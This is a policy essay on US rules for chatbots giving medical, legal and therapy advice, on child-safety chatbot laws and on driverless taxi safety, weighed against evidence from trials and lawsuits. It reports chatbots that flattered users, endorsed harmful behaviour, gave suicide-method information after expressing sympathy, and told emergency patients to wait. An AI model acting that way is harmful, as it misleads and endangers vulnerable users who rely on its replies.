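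There was good evidence of harm from chatbots impersonating professionals, but much weaker evidence of harm from other medical and legal advice. Gonzalez could point to chatbots that had given users false medical licence numbers. Those cases support banning false licence numbers, but they have little bearing on a chatbot that explains a lease without claiming to be a lawyer.

*The Justice Gap* (2022), a report by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, found that low-income Americans get no help or not enough for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. For most of these people, the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine or a guess. Artificial Lawyer's *New York’s Anti-AI Bill Looks Like Protectionism* describes a case that involves no vulnerable consumer, in which a company's sales staff might use an AI tool to choose and sign a standard confidentiality agreement.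 Under a broad reading of the bill, they would need a lawyer to do it.

Gonzalez's own amendment also showed that a milder rule was possible. The original text would therefore have protected professionals from competition, whatever its sponsors intended, while the amended text would mostly protect the public. Legislators elsewhere have also been wary of the broad version. In Virginia, they tabled a similar bill, HB 669, in committee, according to Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026).

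Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute argues more broadly in Reason that the state shouldn't restrict chatbots from giving information on law or mental health, just as nobody would ask libraries to remove books on those subjects because some readers might misuse them. The comparison works for general information but is weaker when someone describes her symptoms and gets a recommendation, because a chatbot, unlike a book, can ask whether she is pregnant.

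### Controls that already exist

Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI under the state's existing rules on practising medicine, seeking an injunction against bots that pose as licensed professionals and give medical advice. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* calls the case the first of its kind announced by a governor. If Pennsylvania wins, other states may find that their old licensing laws are enough. California instead passed an explicit law, AB 489, which has been in force since January 2026 and bars AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice.

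The Federal Trade Commission set a precedent for legal services in its case against DoNotPay, which advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency accused the company of never testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. Under a January 2025 order, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to stop making such advertising claims without evidence, but it could keep selling the software.

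The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to regulating the quality of medical answers. It treats a product as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the conditions, which include that the software must advise a health professional and let them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A symptom checker for the public can't use this exemption because it advises patients. The FDA confirms that its device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers that meets the definition of a device.

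Under a separate policy, the FDA does not regulate low-risk "general wellness" products. To qualify, they must not imply that they diagnose or manage a medical condition, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*.

The FDA loosened its guidance on both kinds of product on 6 January 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. FDA lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) observed in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither guidance document specifically mentions AI and that the agency, unusually, had not asked for public comment. The FDA replaced one of the documents 23 days later with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026).

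General-purpose chatbots fit badly into this scheme because it relies heavily on the maker's intent. An app sold for diagnosing rashes is a device, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot that diagnoses the same rashes can argue that it never intended that use. The scheme may even discourage good practice, since a developer that tests its chatbot on medical emergencies and advertises the results looks more like a device maker than one that doesn't.

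### Utah's trial of AI prescribing

Utah has let a company called Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctors review the system's output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. Patients pay $4 for a renewal, and the company can send anyone the AI doesn't clear to a free video visit with a physician. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Utah's Department of Commerce expects much of the benefit to come from fewer missed doses, since renewals make up about 80% of medication activity and delays are common.

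In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, including about 65 that a doctor would not have approved.

The trial didn't collect the information needed to judge whether 65 disagreements is a lot. In each case, the doctor may have wanted a routine blood test first or spotted a dangerous interaction. Two doctors would also disagree with each other some of the time, and without knowing how often, nobody can tell how much of the 9% is due to AI error. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

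Utah's regulators seem to be asking the right kind of question. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the AI should need access to a patient's health record from an in-person provider. The office compared the system with American clinicians, who often renew prescriptions with incomplete information, rather than with an ideal doctor who has read the whole file.

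The American Medical Association is more cautious. Its chief executive, John Whyte, responded to Utah's announcement by warning that using AI without physicians' input poses serious risks to patients and physicians. The association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", meaning software that assists doctors rather than replaces them. Doctors have an obvious financial interest in that position, but the 65 disagreements are also a reason to keep a doctor involved for now. Utah's design allows for this by removing the reviewers only after the early cases.

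### How accurate is the medical advice?

Microsoft published some of the strongest evidence for AI diagnosis in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its MAI-DxO system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36%. This comparison is a little unfair to the physicians, because generalists would normally refer such patients to a specialist. That objection is weaker for more typical emergency cases, where the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

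These results undermine the assumption that a licensed human is always the safer source of a diagnosis, but they don't establish that a person at home would do as well with a chatbot. MAI-DxO chose the questions and the simulated case supplied the answers, whereas a parent using a chatbot has to decide what to mention.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people make medical decisions. They gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases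 and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than people using their usual methods.

Those models are more than two years old, and current ones are far better at asking follow-up questions, so the trial doesn't show how much today's chatbots help. Its warning about methods is less dated. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, and found that these didn't predict how real people would fare. Microsoft's cases were also simulated.

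Professionals can also fail to benefit from a good model. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources.

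### Why users do worse than the model

A chatbot's answer can go wrong at several steps before it helps anyone. Suppose a model identifies the right condition 95% of the time when it has all the facts and 50% of the time when it doesn't, and eight users in ten describe their symptoms fully. The model then names the right condition in 86% of conversations (76% from the full descriptions and 10% from the partial ones). But it usually lists several possibilities, and if users pick out the right one only 60% of the time, they end up with the right condition in about 52% of conversations.

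Improving the model's score from 95% to 99% would raise that figure by only about two points. If the chatbot explained its answer more clearly, so that users picked out the right condition 90% of the time, the figure would rise to 77%. So a company may do more for its users' health by redesigning the conversation than by improving the model, and a regulator who looks only at exam scores would miss this. The virus experiment found a similar gap between a model's test score and what beginners could do with it.

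The break-even figures in the earlier thousand-patient example therefore have to refer to how well people do with a tool, which is much harder to measure than the accuracy of the tool alone.

Average accuracy can also hide the worst mistakes. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 60 medical cases and varied the details to produce 960 responses from OpenAI's health product. The product recognized textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of the cases that doctors had classed as emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. For some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within a day or so, it recommended seeing a doctor in the next 24 to 48 hours.

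If 5,000 of 100,000 conversations involve emergencies, a chatbot that misses 52% of the emergencies and is right about everything else gives 2,600 people the wrong advice but still has an overall accuracy of 97.4%. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency, but it would also send people who didn't need to go, so a useful test has to count both kinds of error. Ramaswamy and colleagues used written cases, so their test didn't measure what real users would do. Users might have ignored the advice or added a detail that changed it. OpenAI has also released newer models since the test.

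### What a ban on impersonation would miss

Roberts proposes a law that would stop chatbots from falsely claiming to hold a licence, falsely claiming that a human professional had reviewed an answer, or using protected titles misleadingly. It would cover Emilie, but not a chatbot that explains a lease, helps someone prepare questions for a doctor, or gives a frank opinion on a rash, as long as nobody had presented it as a professional.

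It would also not cover the chatbot that told a patient with ketoacidosis to wait. That chatbot didn't pretend to be a doctor, but its advice could have killed a real patient.

A careless draft could make such cases worse. The Business Council of New York State asked for a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, for AI products that identify themselves as AI, claim no licence and tell users to consult a professional. That protection would do no harm if it applied only to claims of impersonation, but if a court extended it to ordinary negligence, a company could escape responsibility for a dangerous answer by ending it with "please see a doctor".

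Legislators who want to deal with honest but dangerous advice have options short of the original S7263. They could keep negligence claims open and require companies that promote chatbots for health questions to test them with ordinary users and publish how many emergencies those users missed. The FDA could help by promising not to treat a general chatbot as a medical device merely because its company published such a test. For legal advice, the tests would count missed deadlines, because a tenant who responds too late to an eviction case can lose her home even if she had a good defence.

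## Therapy chatbots

Illinois bars companies from offering therapy by chatbot, even if the chatbot never pretends to be human. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, HB 1806, on 1 August 2025, and other states have since copied all or part of it. Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates what their makers tell users and do with users' data. Researchers have found that chatbots built for therapy can ease depression and anxiety, at least under supervision, while families and eight states allege that general chatbots have encouraged suicide. The bans mostly apply to the purpose-built chatbots rather than the general ones.

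### What HB 1806 forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars anyone from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as any service provided to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioral health.

Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping notes and finding referrals. If they record or transcribe a session and use AI on it, the client must first agree in writing. Therapists may let AI draft a treatment plan only if they review and approve the plan. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes reassuring someone in distress.

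The act seems to forbid a therapist from having a client practise calming exercises with a chatbot on bad nights between sessions, even if she reads every transcript. The client can still use ChatGPT on those nights without anyone reviewing the conversations.

The act exempts religious counseling, peer support from people who have lived through similar problems, and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. It has no exception for clinical trials, though researchers could argue that a trial isn't an offer to the public. Its definition of a licensed professional also omits physicians. Read literally, this would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy, which legislators almost certainly did not intend.

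Each violation can carry a fine of up to $10,000, depending on the harm and circumstances. The act doesn't specify whether an app with 5,000 users in Illinois commits one violation or 5,000, so the maximum fine could be $10,000 or $50 million.

### Why general chatbots largely escape

The definition of therapy is broad enough that a strict official could apply it to ChatGPT whenever it comforts someone. But OpenAI could reply that it offers a general assistant and has never offered therapy. It could also try to claim the exemption for self-help materials. As with the FDA's rules on medical devices, much depends on how a company describes its product.

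Ash, an app that marketed itself as the first AI designed for therapy, had no such defense. Within days, it began turning away users in Illinois. Its notice, quoted by Rinehart, said the company had decided not to operate there while the state worked out its policies. Fortune (2025) reports that a later notice urged users to write to their legislators about "misguided legislation" that had banned apps like Ash but left unregulated chatbots free to operate. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) explains that meditation guides such as Calm were unaffected.

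Another app, Earkick, had called its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor". Newsday found that the description had changed to "chatbot for self care". If the software stayed the same, the new label could protect only people who would trust a "counselor" more than they should. A rule about advertising would deal with that problem without removing the product.

As of early December 2026, Illinois does not appear to have brought a public enforcement case under the act, so the act's clearest effect so far is the withdrawal of one purpose-built app. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* predicts that people in the state will still turn to chatbots, and links the growing use of AI for mental health to a shortage of therapists.

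### Patients and jobs

The often-repeated remark that Illinois's law prohibiting AI therapy protects jobs comes from the state's own announcement. *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a release from the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, first mentions protecting patients from unqualified AI products and then "protecting the jobs of Illinois’ thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". The wording is the department's, not a quotation from Pritzker. A longer version of the release includes praise from the state's social workers' association, which called the law a win for professional integrity.

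So the law does badly on the first two parts of the test for protectionism, stated motive and lobbying. But its supporters also have an argument about safety. State Representative Bob Morgan, who sponsored the law, said in the Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy* that the behavioral health system shouldn't be replaced by "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability". A therapist who mishandles a suicidal patient can lose her license. Linda Michaels, a Chicago psychologist, wants to be sure that people who need therapy get it, according to MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025).

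Her concern is strongest for someone who would have seen a therapist but settles for an app. It has little force for someone who can't afford a therapist or is stuck on a waiting list, because the ban doesn't get them a therapist.

### Nevada, Utah and the laws of 2026

Nevada's AB 406 took effect a month before Illinois's law. It forbids AI providers to imply that a system is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor, according to *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app company. It also bans systems "specifically programmed" to provide services that would count as professional mental health care if a human provided them. That wording again covers chatbots built for therapy but probably not general-purpose ones. Nevada also bars schools from using AI as a counselor, psychologist or social worker.

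Utah's HB 452 requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before the first use, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever a user asks. Companies may not sell users' health information or what they type, or use it to target advertising. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a defense if the state later accuses it of breaking the law.

| | What the law mainly does | Can a company offer an AI therapist? | Maximum fine per violation |
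|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 1806 | Reserves therapy for licensed humans | No | $10,000 |
| Nevada AB 406 | Bans AI built for, or presented as, professional mental health care | No | $15,000 |
| Utah HB 452 | Requires disclosure and protects users' data | Yes, under those rules | $2,500 |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | Bans advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | Yes, if it doesn't advertise it that way | $5,000 |

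Rhode Island copied the structure of Illinois's law almost word for word in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month. In November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) added Colorado and Maine, for a total of seven bans. Tennessee's law, one of the seven, is a single sentence about advertising, so the number of actual bans is probably smaller. California's governor vetoed a bill on AI therapy, according to Moen.

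A larger group of laws covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Moen counts twelve such laws in eleven states. They typically require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to tell users they are talking to AI. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires a reminder every three hours, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

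Utah's approach lets a good app stay on the market, but its rules don't require the app to work. Illinois avoids that problem only for apps that are openly offered as therapy.

### Trials of purpose-built chatbots

The best-known trial, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025), tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on therapy conversations written by experts. The researchers recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 participants to use Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

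After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, on a scale from 0 to 27. At eight weeks, the gap was about 3.7 points. Anxiety and concerns about weight also fell more in the Therabot group. Participants used the chatbot for more than six hours on average, and they rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

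These effects are large, but a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. People on it know they are not being treated yet, and some may put off looking for other help. The trial can't show whether Therabot works as well as a therapist, or better than an ordinary chatbot.

Staff also watched the conversations and stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four people in the treatment group. A company with a million users would need a very large staff to offer the same protection, so the result supports supervised use much more than an unsupervised app. HB 1806 seems to deny therapists supervised use.

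In *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, Spytska (2025) randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in wartime Ukraine to a purpose-built chatbot called Friend or to three hour-long sessions a week with a psychologist. Anxiety fell by 30% to 35% with the chatbot and 45% to 50% with the psychologist, depending on the scale used to measure it. The chatbot group improved about two thirds as much, at a tiny fraction of the cost. But no group went untreated, so some of the improvement in both groups might have happened without treatment.

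In a newer study of Ash itself, Hull and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used the app and found that their depression and anxiety declined. This is much weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide, because people often start using an app when they feel worst and would have improved without it. The app's maker also took part in the research.

None of these studies tested a general chatbot as a treatment. A four-week trial by Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly varied how 981 people used ChatGPT, including whether they typed or talked and whether the topics were personal. The heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use ChatGPT more.

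The bans therefore mainly affect the kind of product with the best evidence behind it. Therabot's results are not evidence for every app marketed as a therapist, so a state could ask each company for a trial of its own product, as Utah's regulators have begun to do with AI prescribing.

### Unsafe replies

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots messages from imaginary patients with delusions, suicidal thoughts and other serious symptoms. In one, a user who had just lost his job asked for information that could help him attempt suicide. Some chatbots expressed sympathy and then gave him the information. Licensed therapists responded appropriately about 93% of the time. The chatbots did clearly worse, including several sold for therapy, so building a chatbot for therapy doesn't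 guarantee that it is safe.

McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had ranked by risk, putting each question to each chatbot 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude handled the lowest-risk questions well, and none of the three directly answered the highest-risk ones. They were inconsistent on the questions in between, where a worried parent and a person in danger might use the same words.

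Those models are now old, and single questions are in some ways an easy test because the dangerous conversations in the lawsuits often lasted for months. Chatbots also tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official bill analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human answers did. One sycophantic conversation made participants less willing to repair a quarrel and more certain that they were right, yet users trusted the flattering AI more. A therapist has to disagree with patients at times, but a company that measures success by how long people keep chatting has a reason to make its chatbot agreeable.

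Even rare failures can affect many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. In its own evaluation on deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI judged 91% of its updated model's replies acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version.

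### The suicide lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but the judge rejected that defense and let the suit proceed as a product defect case.

The Legal 500's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that in January 2026, families in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas settled five lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health crises. The families had alleged that the chatbots had no age checks, no way to bring in human help, and no warning to parents when a child talked about self-harm. Because the cases settled, no jury decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

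Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' lawsuit alleges that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods that he used. Families filed seven more cases against OpenAI in California in November 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The following month, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about at least six deaths, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut. OpenAI now faces dozens of private lawsuits.

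The number of suicides among chatbot users can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so if a chatbot had 100 million typical American users, about 14,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect. Some people may also be alive because a chatbot persuaded them to call a crisis line, and court records don't include these people. But a transcript can show that a particular reply was dangerous, and a company can fix the problem without waiting for population-wide statistics.

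On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Each state sued in its own court, so the eight cases could end differently (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although it encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and helped people plan violence. They are suing under consumer protection and public nuisance law, and the allegations have not yet been proven in court (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026).

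The states want penalties, damages, OpenAI's profits from harmed young users, and orders changing how ChatGPT treats young users. Some also want the company to delete data about minors. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections.

The states also want to restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. This demand has little to do with therapy, and a judge hearing a case about teenagers and misleading advertising would be poorly placed to decide it. Frontier laws are meant to handle this kind of issue. The rest of the suits fit the argument against blanket rules fairly well, because they target specific conduct under laws that already apply to every business.

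### Children in New York

People usually argue that adults should be free to use a chatbot because they can judge it for themselves and stop using it. A lonely 13-year-old may not be able to do either, and her parents may never see the conversations. New York and California responded with different laws in autumn 2026.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October. The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who was also behind S7263, developed it with the state's attorney general and the advocacy group Common Sense Media. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that a chatbot may not have when it talks to anyone under 18. Few people would defend some of them, such as promoting suicide, producing sexually explicit content, or telling a child to keep secrets from adults.

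Other prohibitions in New York's act cover ordinary conversation. A chatbot may not flatter a child, present anything as its own opinion, or imply a personal or professional relationship. If a 12-year-old shares a poem and the chatbot calls it lovely, a prosecutor could call that flattery, because the act doesn't define the word. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the act's categories are broad or undefined (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Boston 25 News).

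Two of the bans could make children less safe. A chatbot may not ask unprompted questions about a child's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a boy asks for help with algebra and mentions that he hasn't slept for three days, asking how he feels might break the law. The chatbot also may not use what a child said about her health more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. If she talked about hurting herself on Monday, the chatbot might have to ignore that on Tuesday. New York's earlier companion law still requires a response when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but that requirement won't cover every hint.

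The act covers nearly any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, apart from tools confined to purposes such as customer service or research. The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) warns healthcare providers that their chatbots may be covered. The act also affects adults, because a company can't just take a user's word that they are over 18. Anyone who refuses an age check gets the children's version. The company must offer at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous, which reduces the loss of privacy but doesn't eliminate it.

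Hochul argued that under New York's act, minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends. Common Sense Media called the act the country's strongest child safety law for AI. The industry group Tech:NYC objected to the act's "vague language" and to cutting children off from tools that help them learn, according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026).

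### Children in California

California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, relies more on the company's own assessment of risk, as the frontier laws do. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children, document its findings and take reasonable measures against those risks (text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

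If the company lets children use the chatbot, it must also turn off long-term memory and notifications by default, and limit use to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change those settings. If the company sees a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a connected parent, when that is safe for the child, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

| | New York S9051B | California SB 1119 |
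|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; most duties from 1 July 2027 |
| Main method | Bans twelve features | Risk assessments, default limits and audits |
| Chatbots covered | Nearly any that hold an ongoing conversation | Those able to meet a user's social needs |
| Users whose age is unknown | Get the children's version | Get most of the children's protections |
| Memory | No use of personal or health information after 12 hours or in a later session | Off by default, except where needed for safety and some other purposes |
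| Who can sue | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents |
| Maximum penalty | $25,000 per violation | $15,000 per affected child, if intentional |

Independent auditors will check compliance by 2029 and every two years after that, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The public will see only a summary of each audit.

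Legislators met several of the objections that business groups had raised to an earlier draft. That draft, from June, required annual audits, allowed punitive damages, and banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, a term the groups considered subjective. The final act instead refers to praise that is "disproportionate to the context", so a chatbot could probably call a child's poem lovely but not the best ever written. The act also repeals overlapping 2025 rules for minors, which TechNet had complained about.

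Other objections still apply. TechNet pointed out that the definition of a companion chatbot includes general-purpose systems, so a teenager may lose access halfway through an essay when the two-hour limit runs out. Startups must still pay for risk assessments, a cost OpenAI can afford more easily. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Some children's advocates, however, wanted California to adopt New York's clearer ban on simulated friendship.

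### A principle for accepting some of these laws

Supporters of light consumer rules can consistently accept special protection for children while arguing that adults don't need the state to choose their therapists. Milton Friedman, who wanted to abolish medical licensing, wrote in *Capitalism and Freedom* that freedom is a tenable objective only for responsible individuals, and he didn't count children among them.

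But if age alone could justify a rule, a legislature could ban children from AI altogether. When Newsom vetoed a stricter child safety bill in 2025, he wrote that he wanted to protect children without a rule that would "effectively ban the use of the technology" (California Legislature, *AB 1064*). That suggests a second condition, that a rule should target dangerous behavior and allow a company to offer its product if it eliminates the danger.

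SB 1119 mostly meets this condition. Like Illinois's ban, HB 1806, it restricts therapy by chatbots, requiring reasonable measures to stop them from diagnosing or treating children. But it exempts products that are built for that purpose, regulated by the FDA as medical devices, and covered by federal health privacy law. A company with a good therapy app for teenagers therefore has a legal, though expensive, way to offer it. HB 1806 has no such exemption. It would forbid a company to offer a chatbot as therapy, even to adults, and even if the chatbot outperformed every therapist in Illinois.

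S9051B is a harder case. Its bans on encouraging self-harm and secrecy easily meet the condition, but its bans on opinions and on remembering a child's health problems would apply even when the opinion or memory plainly helped the child. The attorney general can write implementing rules and could use them to define flattery and protect questions asked out of concern for a child's safety. Legislators may have to amend the limit on memory themselves.

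Defenders of the Illinois law could reply that adults looking for therapy are vulnerable too, since someone with severe depression or psychosis may be no better than a child at recognizing bad advice. This is a good reason to require crisis referrals for users of every age, as many of the companion laws do, and to require testing on conversations with people who are delusional or suicidal. It is a weaker reason to ban therapy apps for everyone, because most people who want help with anxiety or a bad breakup can decide for themselves, and those in the greatest danger could still talk to a general chatbot.

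## Self-driving cars

A driverless taxi can kill a cyclist who never agreed to ride in one, whereas an adult who confides in a therapy chatbot mostly puts herself at risk. So even people who want light rules on consumer uses tend to accept some regulation of driverless cars. Brian Williamson, writing for the foreign-policy institute CEPA, argues that governments shouldn't single out AI for extra safety rules. But he accepts that an autonomous driver might start with a restricted licence, like a new human driver, with limits on when and where it may drive.

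The dispute is over what kind of rule to have. Some rules depend on how well the cars drive. They require a company to report crashes and fix defects, and let officials suspend its permit if the results are bad. Other rules require a human in the vehicle no matter how well it drives. These are closer to Illinois's therapy ban, because a company could not become exempt by presenting evidence of safety.

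### Who regulates a driverless car

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for vehicle design. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal official approves a new model before it goes on sale. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration regulates how trucking companies operate.

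States decide who may drive on their roads. California requires one permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars and another from its Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Some states require much less, and others don't allow a car to operate without a driver. Cities usually have the least power, and Texas forbids them to regulate driverless cars. Washington, D.C., makes its own decision, and in July 2026 its council held a hearing on a bill to allow fully driverless taxis.

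Two bills in Congress would change this division. Representative Bob Latta introduced one of them, the SELF DRIVE Act, in February 2026. It would stop states and cities from prohibiting automated driving systems "in whole or in part", according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*. It would also set up a national crash database. The lawyer Adam Raviv, quoted in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*, thought an earlier draft would cut the patchwork of state rules "to tatters".

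The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transportation bill, deals with driverless trucks. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*. In mid-November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by early January.

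The truck bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would then have to certify that their trucks meet the standard. To do so, they would use a "safety case", a documented argument that the system is at least as safe as a human-driven truck. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, the case would have to cover the hardware, the software, possible hazards, cybersecurity, and abilities such as recognizing school buses and emergency vehicles.

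The company would write its own safety case, as frontier AI developers write their own safety frameworks. But trucks crash often enough for outsiders to check the safety case against crash records.

### How often driverless taxis crash

The best evidence is about Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. In the latest peer-reviewed study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared 127 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver through September 2025 to human driving in the same four counties. They work for Waymo, but they took its crash data from the reports that NHTSA requires.

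They also matched the human drivers by time of day and day of the week. Taxis do a lot of their driving late at night, when human drivers are more often drunk or tired. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the overall average. People driving where and when Waymo does would have crashed 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver, so comparing Waymo with that average would be unfair to Waymo.

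After this adjustment, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (plausible range 77% to 88%), a reduction of 359 crashes. Of that reduction, 53% came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. The cars also had 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (plausible range 78% to 100%), according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

An independent study, *Rise of the machines*, reached a similar result by another method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. Driverless taxi companies must report tiny scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes from several companies and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers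 in the same areas.

| | Scanlon and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's public dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 127 million, through September 2025 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 271.3 million, through June 2026 |
| Human drivers matched by | Location, day and hour | Urban area and year | Location |
| Injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Serious injuries or deaths | 90% fewer | Too few to compare | 95% fewer |

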